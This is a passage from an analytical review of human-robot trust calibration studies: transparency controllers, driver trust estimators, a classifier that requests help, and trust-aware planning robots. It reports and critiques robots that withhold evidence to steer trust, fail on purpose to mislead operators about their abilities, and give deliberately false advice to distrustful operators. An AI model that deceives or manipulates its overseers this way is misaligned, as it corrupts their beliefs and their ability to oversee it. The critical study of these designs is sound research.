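The workload states differ in speed. The average response time is about 0.7 seconds at low workload and 3.0 seconds at high workload.

Both states can change from one building to the next, depending on the new recommendation, whether the previous one was right, and the level of transparency. In three of the four combinations of recommendation and previous outcome, high transparency was the level most likely to move people from high trust to low. Akash and colleagues attribute this to the images, which let people see when the robot was wrong. More transparency also tended to raise the workload of people who had been finding the task easy. For people whose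 workload was already high, medium transparency gave more relief than low, perhaps because the recommendation alone left them unsure what to do.

### An objective measured in seconds

The controller chooses a transparency level for each building to maximize the discounted sum of

R = ζR_T + (1 − ζ)R_W.

R_T is minus the expected number of seconds lost through the choice of armor, and R_W is minus the expected response time. The weight ζ (zeta) sets their relative importance. At ζ = 0.5, a second lost through the choice of armor counts the same as a second spent deciding. At ζ = 0.91, it counts about 10 times as much, and at ζ = 0.95, 19 times as much.

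Akash and colleagues describe the controller as calibrating trust, but neither term measures the gap between trust and reliability. They write that the primary goal of calibration is to achieve the goal of the particular interaction, which here is to make correct decisions quickly. In this sense, "calibrating" trust means setting it to the level that gives the best performance.

In the fitted model, that can be far from matching trust to reliability. When the robot recommends light armor, operators lose an average of 9.0 seconds in the high-trust state and 7.0 in the low-trust state. When it recommends heavy armor, they lose 7.2 seconds in the high-trust state and 17.0 in the low-trust state. Operators therefore lose less time with low trust after a light-armor recommendation and with high trust after a heavy-armor one, although the robot is right 70% of the time in both cases.

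Akash and colleagues' account contains the same tension. They describe people's readiness to follow heavy-armor advice as over-trust, because the robot is only 70% reliable. Yet they write that the controller with ζ = 0.5 always aims to increase trust when the robot recommends heavy armor. Increasing trust in that case makes sense for saving time, since following the advice is the right choice, but not for correcting over-trust.

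R_T also leaves out an important benefit of the images: they can help people reject the robot's wrong recommendations while following the right ones, which is the only way to average less than 7 seconds. The model assumes that compliance depends only on trust, and R_T values each choice using the robot's average reliability. In the model, images can therefore improve decisions only by making people more or less willing to follow the robot.

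### How the controllers compared with fixed transparency

With ζ = 0.5, the controller never showed the images, because the longer response times outweighed the benefit. It mostly used medium transparency. When the robot recommended light armor, the controller added the sensor bar if trust and workload both seemed high. With the two higher weights, it showed the images when its estimated probability of high trust was close to 1, so that the operator would check the recommendation before following it.

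Akash and colleagues tested the three controllers on new participants. In one experiment, 100 people each completed a mission with ζ = 0.5, one with ζ = 0.95 and one with transparency fixed at high. In the other, 97 people completed missions with ζ = 0.91, with transparency fixed at medium and with transparency fixed at high. They randomized the order of missions and included the original fixed-transparency data in the analysis.

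Among the fixed levels, high transparency led to the best armor choices, followed by medium and then low. People decided faster at low and medium transparency than at high. Results for the three controllers fell between those for fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures, and were closer to fixed high when the weight on armor choices was higher. With ζ = 0.91, people made better armor choices than with fixed medium transparency but took longer to decide.

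No controller beat the best fixed level on either measure. Akash and colleagues demonstrate a way to choose a compromise between accuracy and speed by changing ζ. The differences among the policies were highly significant, but a difference between fixed low and fixed high transparency would produce a significant result even if adapting to the operator achieved nothing. Switching between low and high at random would probably also give results between the two. A comparison with random switching, using each level equally often, would show whether estimating trust and workload helps.

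Akash and colleagues name two weaknesses that may have limited the controllers. The model treats trust and workload separately, but they may affect each other. The model also came from missions where transparency never changed, whereas the controllers sometimes changed it quickly from one building to the next. Those changes may affect people too.

The experiments provide no evidence about whether anyone's trust became better calibrated, because Akash and colleagues compared armor choices and response times, not participants' estimates of how often the robot was right. The total time lost through armor choices is not a substitute for those estimates. An operator who wears heavy armor everywhere spends 105 seconds searching 15 buildings, while one who follows the robot but catches half of the cases where it misses gunmen spends 102 seconds on average. The totals are close, but only the second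 operator can tell some of the robot's mistakes from its correct recommendations.

*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* also measures calibration only by results, and it states that it does not attempt to test people's states of trust.

### A car that encourages or warns its driver

*Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020) applied adaptive transparency to Level 2 cars, which steer and control their own speed while the driver supervises. In a Level 3 car, the driver can do something else while the car drives but must take over when the car asks. A driver who trusts the car too much might be unprepared to take over, and one who trusts it too little might never let it drive.

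*Context-Adaptive Management of Drivers' Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Azevedo-Sa, 2020) presents a controller for Level 3 cars whose objective is to match the driver's trust to what the car can do. When the controller detects too little trust, it switches the car to a communication style meant to encourage the driver, and when it detects too much, it switches to one meant to warn them.

Such a controller needs a running estimate of trust. The same group at the University of Michigan developed an estimator from an experiment with 80 people in a driving simulator. The simulated car held its lane and speed but couldn't steer around abandoned vehicles, so it sounded an alarm for the driver to take over. Sometimes it raised a false alarm or missed an obstacle. Meanwhile, the driver played a visually demanding game on a separate screen.

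The estimator uses three measurements to estimate trust on a scale from 0 to 100: the share of time the driver spends looking at the game, the share of time the automation is on, and the rate at which the driver scores points. Participants reported their trust during the experiment so that the researchers could learn how the measurements relate to it. The estimator can then run without these reports.

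It combines its information with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next value from a model of how trust changes and then corrects the prediction using new measurements. The less certain the prediction is compared with the measurements, the larger the correction. Suppose the model predicts trust of 60 after a false alarm, with a variance of 100, while the driver's behavior suggests 80, with a variance of 300. The filter moves its estimate a quarter of the way from 60 to 80, to 65, because 100/(100 + 300) = 0.25.

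These measurements can also reflect things other than trust. A driver who dislikes the game may ignore it and watch the road, which could register as low trust. If that driver in fact trusts the car too much, encouragement would make the problem worse. Misjudging what the car can do would be just as serious, because the controller would move trust toward the wrong level.

Azevedo-Sa reports that the controller raised trust among drivers who trusted the car too little and lowered it among those who trusted it too much. Periods of miscalibration became about 40% shorter on average. This is more direct evidence of calibration than the armor experiments offer, because the result concerns trust and the changes went in both directions. Lowering a driver's trust would not serve the goal of maximizing trust.

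But the length of these periods doesn't show how large the errors were. A driver whose trust is off by 10 points for ten minutes accumulates an error of 100 point-minutes. A driver who is off by 50 points for six minutes accumulates 300, even though the period is 40% shorter. The first driver does better on the calibration objective, which adds up |T − q|. Azevedo-Sa presents better safety and team performance as potential benefits of the controller, whereas in the armor experiments performance was the result and trust was only a means to it.

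The two aims were less separate in the research program behind the controller. The Automotive Research Center's *Modeling Bi-Directional Trust in Semi-Autonomy for Improved System Performance* describes the original problem as drivers underusing a vehicle's autonomy because they trusted it too little. The program therefore aimed from the beginning to increase use of the automation, although the controller was also designed to discourage use when trust was too high.

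### How true information can steer

The armor controller with ζ = 0.5 sometimes steers people using only true information. It hides the sensor bar when the robot recommends heavy armor, the robot's last recommendation was right, and the operator seems to have high trust and low workload. Akash and colleagues explain that low transparency is most likely to keep trust high in this situation, so the controller is withholding evidence because of the effect it would have on the operator's trust.

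Saving the operator time can be a good reason to withhold the same evidence, regardless of trust. Suppose the thermal images would let an operator spot every mistake, but studying them would add 2.3 seconds, the difference in response time between high and low workload. For an operator who otherwise always wears heavy armor, spotting mistakes saves an average of 7.0 − 5.8 = 1.2 seconds after a heavy-armor recommendation and 7.0 − 4.2 = 2.8 seconds after a light-armor one, so the images are worth studying only after a light-armor recommendation. A robot could use this calculation to decide when to show the images, and an operator who knew the rule would have little reason to object. In practice the images are imperfect, so a designer would have to measure how much they improve decisions.

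The armor controller chooses what to show based on the operator's estimated state, the recommendation and the previous result. It doesn't use the content of the images, so the operator can't infer anything extra about the building when they are left out. A controller that did use their content could mislead people much more.

Suppose a robot recommends heavy armor and shows its images only when they don't make the building look empty. Suppose also that the images look empty in 60% of false alarms and in 5% of cases where there really are gunmen. When the robot withholds the images, the probability that the building is empty is

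0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 84%.

An operator who doesn't know the rule will still think there is a 30% chance that the building is empty. They will wear heavy armor, which takes 7 seconds, when light armor would take 6.3 seconds on average. Every image the robot displays is genuine, yet the operator's estimate is wrong by 54 percentage points. Telling the operator the rule would fix this, because they could then treat a missing image as evidence.

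The car's controller raises a different problem, because encouragement and warnings can change a driver's overall trust without explaining what the car does badly. A driver might trust the car by exactly the right amount but expect false alarms, when its real weakness is missing obstacles. This driver would look well calibrated on a single scale from 0 to 100. Azevedo Sa's *Improving Collaboration Between Drivers and Automated Vehicles with Trust Processing Methods* accurately describes the overall approach as "estimating and influencing drivers' trust", since the design specifies the effect a message should have but doesn't ensure that the message leaves the driver better informed.

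Simple additions to both experiments could have shown whether people were steered into false beliefs. After each armor mission, experimenters could have asked how many of the 15 recommendations had been right. One person's answer would reveal little, because a robot with 70% reliability will often be right 9 or 12 times out of 15 by chance, but the average error across 100 people could have shown a bias. Participants could also have judged new recommendations with all the images on display, to test whether they had learned to recognize mistakes. Drivers could have predicted which of several obstacles the car would miss. Comparing these answers between adaptive and fixed communication would have shown whether adaptive communication improved people's judgment or only changed their behavior.

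### A 2025 test with requests for help

In 2025, Warmsley and colleagues tested an image classifier that also adjusts what it tells people based on how they behave. They told participants that it would ask for help when it estimated that its label could be wrong. But in the first round, its threshold for asking also moved five points whenever a participant ignored a request or stepped in without one.

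Suppose the classifier's confidence in a label is 45%. At the starting threshold of 50%, it displays "I Need Assistance". If a participant has ignored three such requests, the threshold has dropped to 35%, so the classifier displays "I Do Not Need Assistance". If another participant has stepped in three times without a request, the threshold has risen to 65%, so it displays "I Need Assistance". These two participants see opposite messages about the same picture because of their own past choices, even though the message is supposed to be about the machine.

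The rule can also make over-reliance worse. The threshold falls whenever a participant ignores a request, even if the classifier's label is wrong, so someone who carelessly lets errors through will get fewer requests for help. The screen shows the classifier's confidence only after the participant has decided, so it can help only with later pictures.

In the second round, the requests depended on predicted trust instead. A neural network estimated trust from whether the classifier had been right, how confident it had been and whether the participant had followed its requests. The estimates were close to participants' own ratings, with a mean squared error of 3.3 on a 100-point scale, or a typical error of about 1.8 points. But in a real task, whether the machine was right often can't be checked straight away, so that input would be missing or late.

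The scoring in this experiment brought team reward much closer to calibration than the scoring in the armor task did. A team got 100 points for a picture if the participant relied on the classifier appropriately and 0 if not. Taking over from a classifier that would have been right earned no points, even if the participant's label was also right. Based on the average number of errors in the first round, teams would score about 87 out of 100 with the classifier that had learned to assess itself and about 72 with the other one.

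All 16 participants had experience with AI, and they could review the classifier's answer to every picture. Warmsley and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to people with less experience or to work where people can't constantly review the machine's answers. Regular feedback also gives people a chance to notice when a machine's messages don't match its performance. A driver looking at another screen, or an operator who never sees the evidence behind a recommendation, would find that much harder.

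## A table-clearing robot that builds trust, and fails on purpose to lower it

The drone, the armor robot and the car influence trust through what they tell people. The table-clearing robot influences trust through its work, by choosing which tasks to do first and whether to do them properly. *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) introduced its planning model, the trust-POMDP, for a robot that never fails. An extended version, published in a journal in 2020, lets the robot fail by accident or on purpose.

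### From payoffs to choices

The robot chooses the order in which it reaches for the three bottles, the can and the glass, and the operator can stop it each time. The full payoffs are:

| Outcome | Each bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stands back, robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Operator stands back, robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Operator steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team always earns more points when the robot succeeds than when the operator intervenes, because a success saves the operator work. Dropping a bottle carries no penalty because the operator can pick it up again, whereas a dropped can spills and a dropped glass breaks. If the robot never fails and the operator never intervenes, the team earns 8 points.

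An operator's choice could depend on everything the robot has done, which is too much for a planner to track. Chen and colleagues replace this history with a single number, the operator's trust on a scale from 1 to 7, and learn two rules about it from data.

Their trust dynamics model predicts the next level of trust, θ′, from the current level, θ:

θ′ ~ N(αθ + β, σ²).

This is a normal distribution with mean αθ + β and variance σ². The values of α, β and σ depend on the object and on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the operator stepped in. To estimate them, Chen and colleagues showed people online videos of the robot clearing the table. After each object, participants answered four questions about trust, such as how much they could count on the robot to do its job. Usable data came from 222 people. The robot always succeeded for 76 of them and failed with high probability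 for the rest. Trust rose after successes, fell after failures, and stayed level or slipped slightly after interventions. Failures lowered trust more when it was high, and successes raised it more when it was low.

The trust-behavior model first turns trust into an estimate of the robot's chance of success. At trust level θ, the operator's estimate for object j is

bⱼ = S(γⱼθ + ηⱼ),

where S(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The operator then stands back with probability S(v), where v is, as before, the number of points they expect from letting the robot proceed. Each object has its own γ and η, so an operator can think the robot better with bottles than with the glass. But the same θ drives all the estimates. If higher trust raises each of them, nothing the robot does can make the operator more confident about bottles and less confident about the glass at the same time.

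The choice rule uses the raw point values, which gives odd results when the stakes are small. An operator who is certain the robot will succeed would still take 27% of bottles away from it, because S(1) = 0.73, but only 5% of glasses, because S(3) = 0.95. The robot's plan depends mostly on the glass, where the stakes are high enough for trust to make a large difference.

The trust-based rule fits the online data slightly better than a rule in which the operator's estimates never change, with log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4. But it has at least three more parameters, and Akaike's criterion, a common way to penalize complexity, deducts one unit of log-likelihood per parameter, which would cancel the gain. People's choices are better support for the rule, since they stopped the robot less often when they trusted it more, and the drop was sharpest for the glass.

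### Bottles first

A robot that plans for team reward can score more by building trust first, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an operator initially thinks the robot has a 70% chance of succeeding with each object. If the robot reaches for the glass first, the operator expects 12 × 0.7 − 9 = −0.6 points and stands back 35% of the time. If successes with the other objects raise the estimate to 90%, the operator stands back 86% of the time. For a robot that never fails, moving the other objects first raises the expected score from the glass from 1.1 to 2.6 points.

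Waiting to take a bottle would gain much less. The operator lets the robot take a bottle 67% of the time at the lower estimate and 71% at the higher, a gain of only 0.04 points per bottle. The robot should therefore clear the bottles while trust is low and leave the glass until last.

Chen and colleagues compared this robot with a "myopic" one that ignored trust and took the objects in order of payoff, starting with the glass and ending with the bottles. Online, 101 people worked with videos of the trust-aware robot and 100 with videos of the myopic one. In the laboratory, 10 people worked with each version of a real robot arm, which they could stop by pressing a button. Participants again filled in the trust questionnaire, but the robot did not use their answers. Compared with the myopic robot, the trust-aware robot had these results:

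| | Online, 201 people | Real robot, 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions on the can | 54% lower | 100% lower |
| Interventions on the glass | 31% lower | 71% lower |
| Team reward | higher (p = 0.006, d = 0.4) | higher (p = 0.004, d = 1.5) |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. Chen and colleagues think the effect was smaller online because some participants weren't paying full attention and all of them watched a video instead of a real robot. The true size of the larger laboratory effect is very uncertain because each group had only 10 people.

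In a 2018 preprint of the extended version, Chen and colleagues report no significant difference in average trust between the trust-aware robot and the myopic one. They suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones. People stopped the myopic robot more often at the start, but when they did let it take the glass or the can, its success made a stronger impression. The trust-aware robot's advantage came from reaching for the glass after trust had grown.

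They then fitted a second trust dynamics model to the laboratory data, with separate values for the first two steps and the last three. A robot that plans with this model takes the can second instead of fourth, because clearing the can successfully raises trust more if it happens early.

These experiments can't show whether people learned when to trust the robot. Participants didn't know that the robot would never fail, but it never did, so every intervention lost points. An operator who never watched or intervened would have earned the maximum of 8. The experiments also don't show whether the robot needed to estimate trust at all. Chen and colleagues did not test a robot that always took the bottles, then the can, then the glass, which might have done just as well.

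Later evidence suggests that easy successes don't reliably build trust. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, asked 32 people to rate their trust in a robot for various tasks before and after watching it perform two of them. In the driving part of the study, people who saw a simulated car succeed at one maneuver rated their trust in it for easier maneuvers an average of 1.25 points away from their rating for the one they had seen, on a seven-point scale. For harder maneuvers, the average difference was 2.43 points. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, people supervised a simulated robot collecting objects from shelves. Under the model fitted to their behavior, an easy success never turns low trust into high trust, while a hard success does so 64% of the time.

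A robot's success with sealed plastic bottles is weak evidence that it can handle thin wine glasses, so people have good reason to generalize slowly from one to the other. Chen and colleagues' participants were right to become more confident that the robot could handle the glass, but only because it happened to be good at handling both.

### Dropping bottles to protect the glass

For the extended version, Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it take the glass is now worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the operator should step in. When this robot can't fail on purpose, the planner makes it reach for the glass first, while trust is still low and the operator is most likely to stop it.

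Chen and colleagues then let the robot fail deliberately with any object and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. Now the robot starts with the can, to find out how much the operator trusts it. If the operator steps in, the robot treats trust as low already and goes on to the glass without failing on purpose. If the operator stands back, it drops all three bottles deliberately and reaches for the glass last, by which time the operator is likely to stop it. (One passage in the journal version has these two responses the wrong way round.)

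The choice rule helps explain why the can is a good test of trust. Suppose one operator thinks the robot has a 95% chance of succeeding with each object, and another thinks it has a 50% chance. The first is only 1.1 times as likely as the second to let the robot take a bottle, so the robot would learn almost nothing about an operator's trust from a bottle. The first is about 20 times as likely to let it take the glass, but trying the glass could lose the team 9 points. For the can, the ratio is about 3, and the robot can usually pick it up.

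The smaller reward for bottles means that deliberate failure loses fewer points. If the operator would have let the robot take all three bottles, dropping them gives up 0.9 points, compared with 3 at the original reward. Letting the robot take the glass loses 7.8 points on average, so the drops raise the expected reward if they make the operator at least 12 percentage points less likely to let it do so. At the original reward, that likelihood would have to fall by 38 percentage points.

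Chen and colleagues compared this robot with one that maximizes trust and ignores the score. The trust-maximizing robot starts with the glass because the operator is most likely to step in at the beginning, and so won't see the robot fail. If the operator doesn't step in and the robot drops the glass, it loses less trust than it would later, when there is more to lose. The team-reward robot also starts with the glass when it has no way to fail deliberately, so two robots with different goals can make the same first move.

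In the preprint, the robot that maximizes team reward earned a mean reward of −1.36 and the one that maximizes trust earned −1.65, over 10,000 simulated runs of each policy. The means in the journal version are −1.33 and −1.67. With so many runs, even a small difference is statistically significant, and Chen and colleagues report an effect size of 0.1, which they describe as small.

Both averages are below the 0 points a team would earn if the operator took every object by hand. If the robot can handle everything but the glass, an operator who knew this and acted on it would earn the team 3 × 0.3 + 2 = 2.9 points. Even with the random mistakes built into the choice rule, such an operator would average more than 2. Informing the operator would therefore have raised the average by roughly ten times the difference between the two policies.

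The results don't show how much the deliberate failures contributed, because the team-reward planner wasn't compared with a version that couldn't fail on purpose. The operators who watched the robot drop bottles on purpose were also all simulated, although the rule for how trust falls after a failure came from people's ratings.

### Would real operators react this way?

Failures lower trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a robot doing construction-style tasks rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a successful delivery and dropped to 57.0 after a scripted failure. Optimistic participants treated single errors as normal, while pessimistic ones wanted to see the robot correct itself. Chen and colleagues use one model of trust for everyone, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A robot using their model might drop three bottles in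 front of someone who would think nothing of it, or someone who was already wary after the first.

For the plan to work, distrust also has to spread from the bottles to the glass. Soh and colleagues found that watching a robot succeed or fail at a task changed people's trust most for similar tasks. Their participants grouped picking up a bottle of soda with picking up a glass cup, so failing at one should lower people's trust in the robot to do the other. Distrust also seemed to spread more easily to harder tasks than to easier ones, although this was not significant at the researchers' threshold.

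When a robot drops a bottle, people most directly lose confidence in its ability to handle bottles. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants staked $2 either on the robot's success or on a coin toss. The study combined each bet with the participant's confidence into a score from −5 to 5, which was positive if they bet on the robot. The average score for the next attempt fell by 3.4 points after one video in which the gripper failed to open and the arm pushed the bottle around, and rose by 1.3 after a success. Putting the wrong object in the trash lowered the score much less, and some people counted it as a success, but the evidence that the type of failure matters was weak (p = 0.034 before correction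 for multiple tests and 0.068 after).

Participants then watched two successful attempts, and their confidence in the robot recovered regardless of which failure they had seen. A robot that drops bottles to make someone careful would therefore have to do so repeatedly.

Some researchers have studied deliberate poor performance with real people. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) lists trust violation as one of five possible methods for calibrating trust. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), users became more involved in balancing a pendulum when the robot intentionally unbalanced it. Neither study tested having a robot drop something harmless so that a person would rescue something fragile.

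### Whether the robot calibrates trust

Chen and colleagues' claim that their policy calibrates trust depends on which of the robot's capabilities one compares trust with.

Suppose the operator first thinks the robot has a 90% chance of succeeding with each object, then lowers every estimate to 30% after it drops three bottles. The robot actually succeeds with the glass 10% of the time, and always succeeds with the bottles and the can unless it fails on purpose. The operator's error about the glass shrinks from 80 percentage points to 20, but the error about the bottles grows from 10 points to 70.

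A single trust score can't show this, because it records only a fall from 90% to 30%. An experimenter who compared that score with the robot's success rate for the glass would conclude that trust had become better calibrated. One who compared it with the average success rate for the five objects, 82%, would find that the operator's error had grown from 8 points to 52.

An overall trust score can be a limited guide to how much people trust a robot with a particular task. Soh and colleagues compared people's answers to Muir's questionnaire, the general measure Chen and colleagues also used, with their trust in the robot for specific tasks. The two were almost perfectly correlated (0.93 to 0.94) for tasks of the same type and difficulty as those people had watched, but the correlation was only 0.5 to 0.6 for tasks of a different type. Soh and colleagues conclude that trust is "more than a simple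 scalar quantity" and criticize the earlier table-clearing model, which three of them had worked on, for treating it as one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation and suggest that future models could represent trust in different functions separately.

The operator's trust should be judged against what the robot can do, even though the operator is right to expect a dropped bottle when the robot has decided to drop it. In the calibration formula, the robot has closed the gap by lowering q until it matches a low T. But the operator needs to know the robot's capabilities to decide what to give it next, and Chen and colleagues themselves use those capabilities as the standard.

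The false belief does no harm in the simulation because the task ends once the table is clear. With a second table, the operator would at first be reluctant to let the robot take bottles that it could easily carry. If the robot took them anyway and succeeded, the operator's trust would rise, and in the model the operator would then also be more willing to let it take the glass. The robot would have to choose between using its skill with bottles and keeping the operator careful about the glass. It would not face this choice if the operator knew which objects it could handle.

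The strategy of failing on purpose also depends on the operator misunderstanding the robot's intent. Chen and colleagues assume that "human teammates will not expect the robot to deceive them on purpose", and that trust therefore depends mainly on how capable the robot seems. An operator who found out about the deliberate drops would have reason to question every later failure. The trust dynamics model doesn't cover this case, because it comes from data on people who had no reason to think a failure was intentional.

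An operator who knew the robot's full policy could interpret the drops correctly. If the robot drops bottles only when the glass is in danger, a dropped bottle is a warning about the glass, and the operator would step in when the robot reaches for it without concluding anything about the robot's skill with bottles. Nobody told the simulated operators the policy, and the robot's plan works by misleading them about its abilities.

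### The defense that the arm cannot speak

Chen and colleagues agree that a robot should tell an over-trusting person about its limits. They write that people can do this in words, but their robot arm cannot speak, so it shows its limits by failing on purpose.

They also doubt that words would be enough, because trust builds up over time and people may rely on a robot even after it has indicated that it can't do something. Their example is Tesla's instruction to drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, which drivers may ignore after the system has worked well for thousands of miles. In Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment, the reliability indicator alone hardly changed people's choices, which gives this argument some support, but the text cue changed many of them. Even if drivers ignore a standing instruction, people might still heed a specific warning given as the robot reaches for the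 glass.

The operator could also learn from a source other than the arm that the robot often drops wine glasses. The instructions given to participants in the experiments included the payoff table and could have included this warning too. A light or screen beside the arm could have given the warning during the task.

An even simpler solution would be for the robot to leave the glass for the operator. At each step of the trust-POMDP, the robot must reach for one of the remaining objects, so it eventually has to reach for the glass and rely on the operator to stop it. Leaving the glass would earn 0 points, the same as an intervention, and would remove the risk of losing 9. Deliberate failure looks useful partly because the designers gave the robot no way to leave an object for the operator.

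A robot arm can also explain its limits through movement. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) describes a method for when a robot's hand can get no further with a task. The robot uses the rest of its body to imitate what the hand would have done. If a cup is too heavy to lift, for example, the hand stays on the cup while the elbow rises, sinks back and rises again. An optimization program finds the motion by keeping the hand fixed and moving the elbow, shoulder and base as far as possible in the direction the hand should have gone. The program takes between half a second and a few seconds, so the robot could produce the motion during a task.

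Kwon and colleagues showed 120 people videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup or turning a locked door handle. Half saw the new motions, and the other half saw the robot approach and retreat repeatedly, which was the best existing automatic method. When asked to rank four possible goals, 95% of those who saw the new motions ranked the right one first, compared with 60% of the other group. They were also better at identifying why the robot was stuck. When participants then compared the two kinds of motion, they were more willing to help the robot that used the new ones. Chen and colleagues' robot needs people to be willing to help in the same way when it reaches for the glass.

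The method as it stood would not have solved the wine glass problem. It works when the hand can't move an object to where it should go, and Kwon and colleagues say it does not cover failures of grasping or perception. Dropping a glass is probably a grasping failure. But their results weaken the argument that a silent arm must either fail deliberately or communicate nothing. Kwon and colleagues also point out that an actual failure often doesn't clearly show what the robot was trying to do or why it couldn't. A dropped bottle is especially unclear because it is meant to warn the operator about a different object.

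### A robot that shows what it cannot do

Lee, Fong and colleagues also let a robot fail on purpose to communicate, but rewarded it for leaving the person with accurate beliefs. A person and a Fetch robot, a mobile robot with one arm, collected the items on a shopping list that only the person could see. The person was not allowed to pick up a corrosive cleaning agent, and the robot could not pick up small sweets. Half of the yellow cups were faulty, with marks visible only under ultraviolet light. The person had a 50% chance of picking a good cup, and the robot 80%.

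Lee and colleagues model the person's belief about each kind of item separately, as a count of successes and failures. If the person starts with one success and one failure for the sweets, they give the robot a 50% chance of success. The robot can then choose an action that counts as a second failure, which lowers the estimate to 33%. Because the robot's true chance is 0%, the overlap between belief and truth rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and the robot gets a larger calibration reward. If it did the same with a green cup that it could always pick up, the overlap would fall from 0.50 to 0.33. Pretending to be unable to do something therefore reduces the robot's reward, whereas under Chen and colleagues' formula the robot loses only the points for the bottle.

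In the experiment, the robot hovered above the sweets to show that it couldn't pick them up, but didn't drop anything. Lee and colleagues recommend this kind of display over real failures. People could likewise indicate an item they were unable to pick up.

Half of the 28 participants worked with this robot, and half worked with one that inferred the shopping list but did not model either partner's abilities. Of the 28, 24 passed a consistency check. Each pair played five rounds. Teams with the first robot earned significantly more in the last three rounds (p = 0.002), and people reported more trust in it at the end (p = 0.04). After each round, participants also said whether the robot was better or worse than they were at picking up each item, and their answers became more accurate over time.

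Unlike the table-clearing experiments, this one measured whether people's beliefs about particular abilities became more accurate. But it can't show how much the hovering helped, because the second robot lacked both a model of the person's abilities and a calibration reward. Some of the gain may have come from the first robot learning that the person couldn't pick up the cleaning agent, which would have helped even if the person had learned nothing about the robot.

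### Robots that fail by accident and ask for help

Later experiments have tested trust-POMDPs with robots that really fail. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* also lets the robot hand a task over, which the table-clearing arm couldn't do. The simulated robot collects objects from shelves and succeeds 97% of the time when the way is clear and 75% when there are obstacles. The team earns 3 points for a success, 1 for a request for help and none for an interruption by the supervisor, and it loses 4 for a failure.

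The best policy turned out to be simple. The robot never asks for help with easy objects, and asks for help with hard ones unless the probability that the supervisor has high trust is above about 0.73. One can find the same threshold without planning ahead. A hard attempt that the supervisor allows is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Supervisors with high trust allow 94% of these attempts and those with low trust allow 43%, so an attempt is worth 1.18 points with high trust and 0.54 with low trust. If p is the probability of high trust, attempting beats the 1 point for asking when

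1.18p + 0.54(1 − p) > 1,

which requires p to be above about 0.72, or 0.73 before rounding. In this task, the planner gains little or nothing from trying to change trust for later. The robot adapts to the trust it finds, which gives it much less reason to steer than the robot that drops bottles.

Eighteen people worked with the trust-aware robot and with one that never asked for help, in random order. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other, a significant difference. People also rated their trust in the trust-aware robot higher afterwards. The median of 84 is higher than the model predicts. Even with a supervisor whose trust was always high, 20 easy and 20 hard objects should earn about 79 points on average, so luck probably accounts for part of the gap.

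*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) made the task harder by having people track a moving target while they supervised the robot. The robot used their behavior to estimate their trust and their engagement with the tracking task. With most participants, it earned more than a robot that always attempted the collection itself.

Asking for help is more honest than dropping a bottle, because the robot openly gives up a task that it might fail. But the supervisor can't tell from a request how difficult the object is. The robot has a 75% chance of success with every hard object, and whether it asks for help depends on its estimate of the supervisor's trust, much as the requests from Warmsley and colleagues' classifier depended on the participant. A supervisor with low trust might see the requests and underestimate the robot's ability. In the fitted model, requests for help with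 hard objects raise low trust with a probability of 0.13, but that estimate is very uncertain. A successful attempt at a hard object raises low trust far more often, but this robot stops making those attempts when trust is low.

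## Robots that give false advice to operators who distrust them

A robot's false advice can lead operators to the right action if they distrust the robot and tend to do the opposite of what it recommends. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) showed that a robot planning for team reward would give such advice, and *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) found the same behavior in a card game. Both research groups then added trust to the robot's reward to discourage it. All the operators in both studies were simulated, so the results depend on assumptions about how people behave, which need separate evidence.

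### Searching 15 sites for threats

In Guo and colleagues' task, a person and a robot search 15 sites in a town. The chance of a threat at a site can be anything from 0 to 100%, with all values equally likely. A briefing gives the operator a rough estimate of the danger at each site. The robot enters first, gets a more accurate estimate, and recommends going in with or without protective gear, which takes a long time to put on. Adding up injuries and time with the weights in the simulation, the team loses this many points at each site:

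| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Operator wears gear | 61 | 50 |
| Operator goes without | 110 | 6 |

If the chance of a threat is d, wearing gear loses 50 + 11d points on average and going without loses 6 + 104d. Wearing gear is better when d is above 44/93, or about 47%.

Expected trust is again α/(α + β), where α is the total of good experiences and β is the total of bad ones. A correct recommendation adds 10 to α, and a wrong one adds 20 to β. An operator who starts with α = 50 and β = 100 has an expected trust of 0.33. A recommendation counts as correct if it matches what the team finds at the site, whether or not the operator followed it.

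With this rule, trust stays below the robot's accuracy. Even an honest robot with a good scanner is right only about 75% of the time, because at many sites the danger is close to 50%. Each site adds an average of 7.5 to α and 5 to β, so over a long mission trust approaches 7.5/12.5, or 0.6.

### Two models of a distrustful operator

In both of Guo and colleagues' trust-behavior models, the operator follows the robot's recommendation with a probability equal to their trust, T. Otherwise, the operator in the reverse psychology model does the opposite, while the operator in the disuse model ignores the recommendation and uses their own judgment, wearing gear with a probability equal to the danger level in the briefing.

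Let Δ be the number of points the team loses, on average, if the operator makes the worse choice instead of the better one. Under the reverse psychology model, honest advice leads to the better choice with probability T and false advice leads to it with probability 1 − T. The immediate advantage of honest advice is therefore

TΔ − (1 − T)Δ = (2T − 1)Δ,

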